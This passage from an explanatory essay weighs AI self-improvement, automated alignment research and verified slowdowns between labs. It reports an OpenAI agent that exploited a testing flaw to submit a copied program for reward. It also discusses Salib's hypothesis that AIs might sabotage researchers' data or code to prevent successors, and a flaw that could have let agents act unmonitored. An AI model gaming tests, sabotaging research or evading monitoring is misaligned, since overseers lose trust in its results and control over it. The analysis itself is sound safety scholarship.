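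The model also has only two players. With five developers and risks that add up, the Prisoner's Dilemma would begin at 1/5 instead of 1/2. The model ignores the damage to everyone else, and it treats starting as a single decision, while real companies automate their research gradually. Perhaps most importantly, it keeps *r* fixed, even though the main argument for waiting is that safety research could reduce *r*.

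### Letting AI do the safety work

AI itself might do much of that safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which agents running on Claude worked on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of using a weaker model to train a stronger one reliably. The weak supervisor's own performance set the floor, and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers set the ceiling. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

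$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a result of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

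The result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic uses in its products. The experiment was also easier to score than the problem it represents. Anthropic could calculate the ceiling because it had the correct answers, but people would need weak-to-strong supervision most when nobody has the answers. So the experiment shows that agents can do safety research very well when they can use a score to measure their success, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can do so when people can't check the answer.

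Reward hacking is a practical difficulty in letting AI build its successors. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent that was meant to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown flaw in the testing system, used it to access the original program, and submitted a copy, which earned a high reward. An AI safety researcher that found a similar shortcut could report a method that works only on the test.

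Conitzer welcomes some help from AI, but he thinks fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction. Building the AI that takes over the research would be the last piece of alignment work people did. That AI would either share humanity's aims or not, so people would have to get it right before the automated research could help them. Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues also wrote a 2026 paper titled *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

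Under Pachocki's plan, OpenAI would build an automated researcher, and people would work with it on alignment in repeated rounds. That avoids Conitzer's objection as long as people can judge what each round produces. Anthropic admits it is unsure how this would end. Aligned models might find solutions that people have missed, or today's rare faults might compound from one model to the next until people lose control.

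### Whether an AI would want a successor

Salib argues that a capable AI would face the same problem as its developers. If it can't align a more capable successor, the successor threatens its goals just as it might threaten the developers' goals. He uses words like "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how such a system would behave, and makes no claim about its inner life.

An AI could try to avoid the problem by training its successor on the same score it was trained on. Salib explains why this might fail. Suppose that training rewards an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same score, and the successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor scores higher, but the original AI has a stronger competitor for its metal.

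Researchers have seen simpler versions of this. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When the researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys, even those it didn't need.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger, and to align a successor with its own goals. Salib considers all six orders:

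| Order | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Starts, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
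| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He expects the order to be "recognise, improve, align", meaning that AIs will first see the danger in self-improvement, then become able to improve themselves, and only later be able to align the improved systems. An AI that deliberately improves itself must understand that it has goals and that a better system might pursue them differently, and it needs to understand little else to see the danger. Alignment should come last because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one. Progress would then level off around human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AIs. If alignment were easy enough to come before self-improvement, people would probably solve it soon too.

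Salib recognises that people could keep improving AI anyway, either by doing the work themselves or by using tool-like systems unaware of their own goals. This seriously limits his argument, because people still decide what Anthropic and OpenAI build. Salib noted in 2024 that GPT-4 could explain the danger a stronger AI would pose to a weaker one, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so being able to explain the danger evidently doesn't stop a model from doing the work.

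The argument is also weaker for changes that don't alter a model's weights. A coding agent that gives itself a better editing tool has less reason to expect its goals to change than one that trains a replacement.

A contributor to *on the adolescence of technology*, a page on the forum LessWrong, agrees that an AI much smarter than people would pause full self-improvement until it had solved alignment, but still expects the AI to overtake humanity in every strategically important ability it could gain safely. Partial solutions to alignment might also be easier for the AI than for people because it is software.

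Even if Salib is right, an AI's reluctance to build successors would not give people control. He suggests that AIs might stop people from building dangerous successors by corrupting researchers' data or adding bugs to their code. A developer that discovered this sabotage would have to treat it as misalignment, because the developer could not tell whether the AI was protecting people or only itself. An AI that learned to align successors with its own goals would also lose its reason to wait, whatever those goals were.

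### What a verified slowdown would need

Companies and governments would therefore have to arrange any slowdown themselves. Anthropic says a slowdown would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes. A single company can pause immediately, but this mainly changes who is in the lead.

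Conitzer's model can show how good the verification has to be. When the risks don't add up and *r* exceeds 1, a developer that abstains needs only enough confidence that its rival is abstaining too. If *s* is the chance that the rival is secretly going ahead, abstaining has an expected payoff of −*rs*, and starting has a payoff of 1 − *r*. So abstaining is better when

$$s < 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

With *r* at 3/2, a developer should abstain only if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below one third. With *r* at 10, it should abstain even if it thinks that chance is 80%. Developers who believe the technology is more dangerous can therefore accept less reliable verification.

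In a Prisoner's Dilemma, information alone doesn't prevent cheating, because each side gains by cheating even when it knows the other is abstaining. At *r* = 3/4 the gain is 1/4. The penalty needed to deter cheating would be smaller with better detection. If inspectors would catch only one cheat in five, it would have to exceed 1.25, more than the whole benefit of starting.

Detection is difficult, however. Anthropic points out that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and that its inputs have many other uses. The same chips can train a model or run one for customers, so an inspector who sees a busy data centre still has to find out what the chips are doing. Countries have verified compliance with other agreements, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Anthropic notes that the infrastructure and trust this required took decades to build.

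Automated research makes inspection even harder. Final training runs use only a small part of a company's research computation, so a limit on those runs alone would miss most of it. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would need to know which model did which research, which they could get only from the company's internal records. METR has had extensive access at Anthropic, with the company's consent. A joint slowdown would need similar access to rival companies in several countries. Inspectors would also have to check that the records were complete, because inspectors at OpenAI found a flaw that could have let agents act unmonitored.
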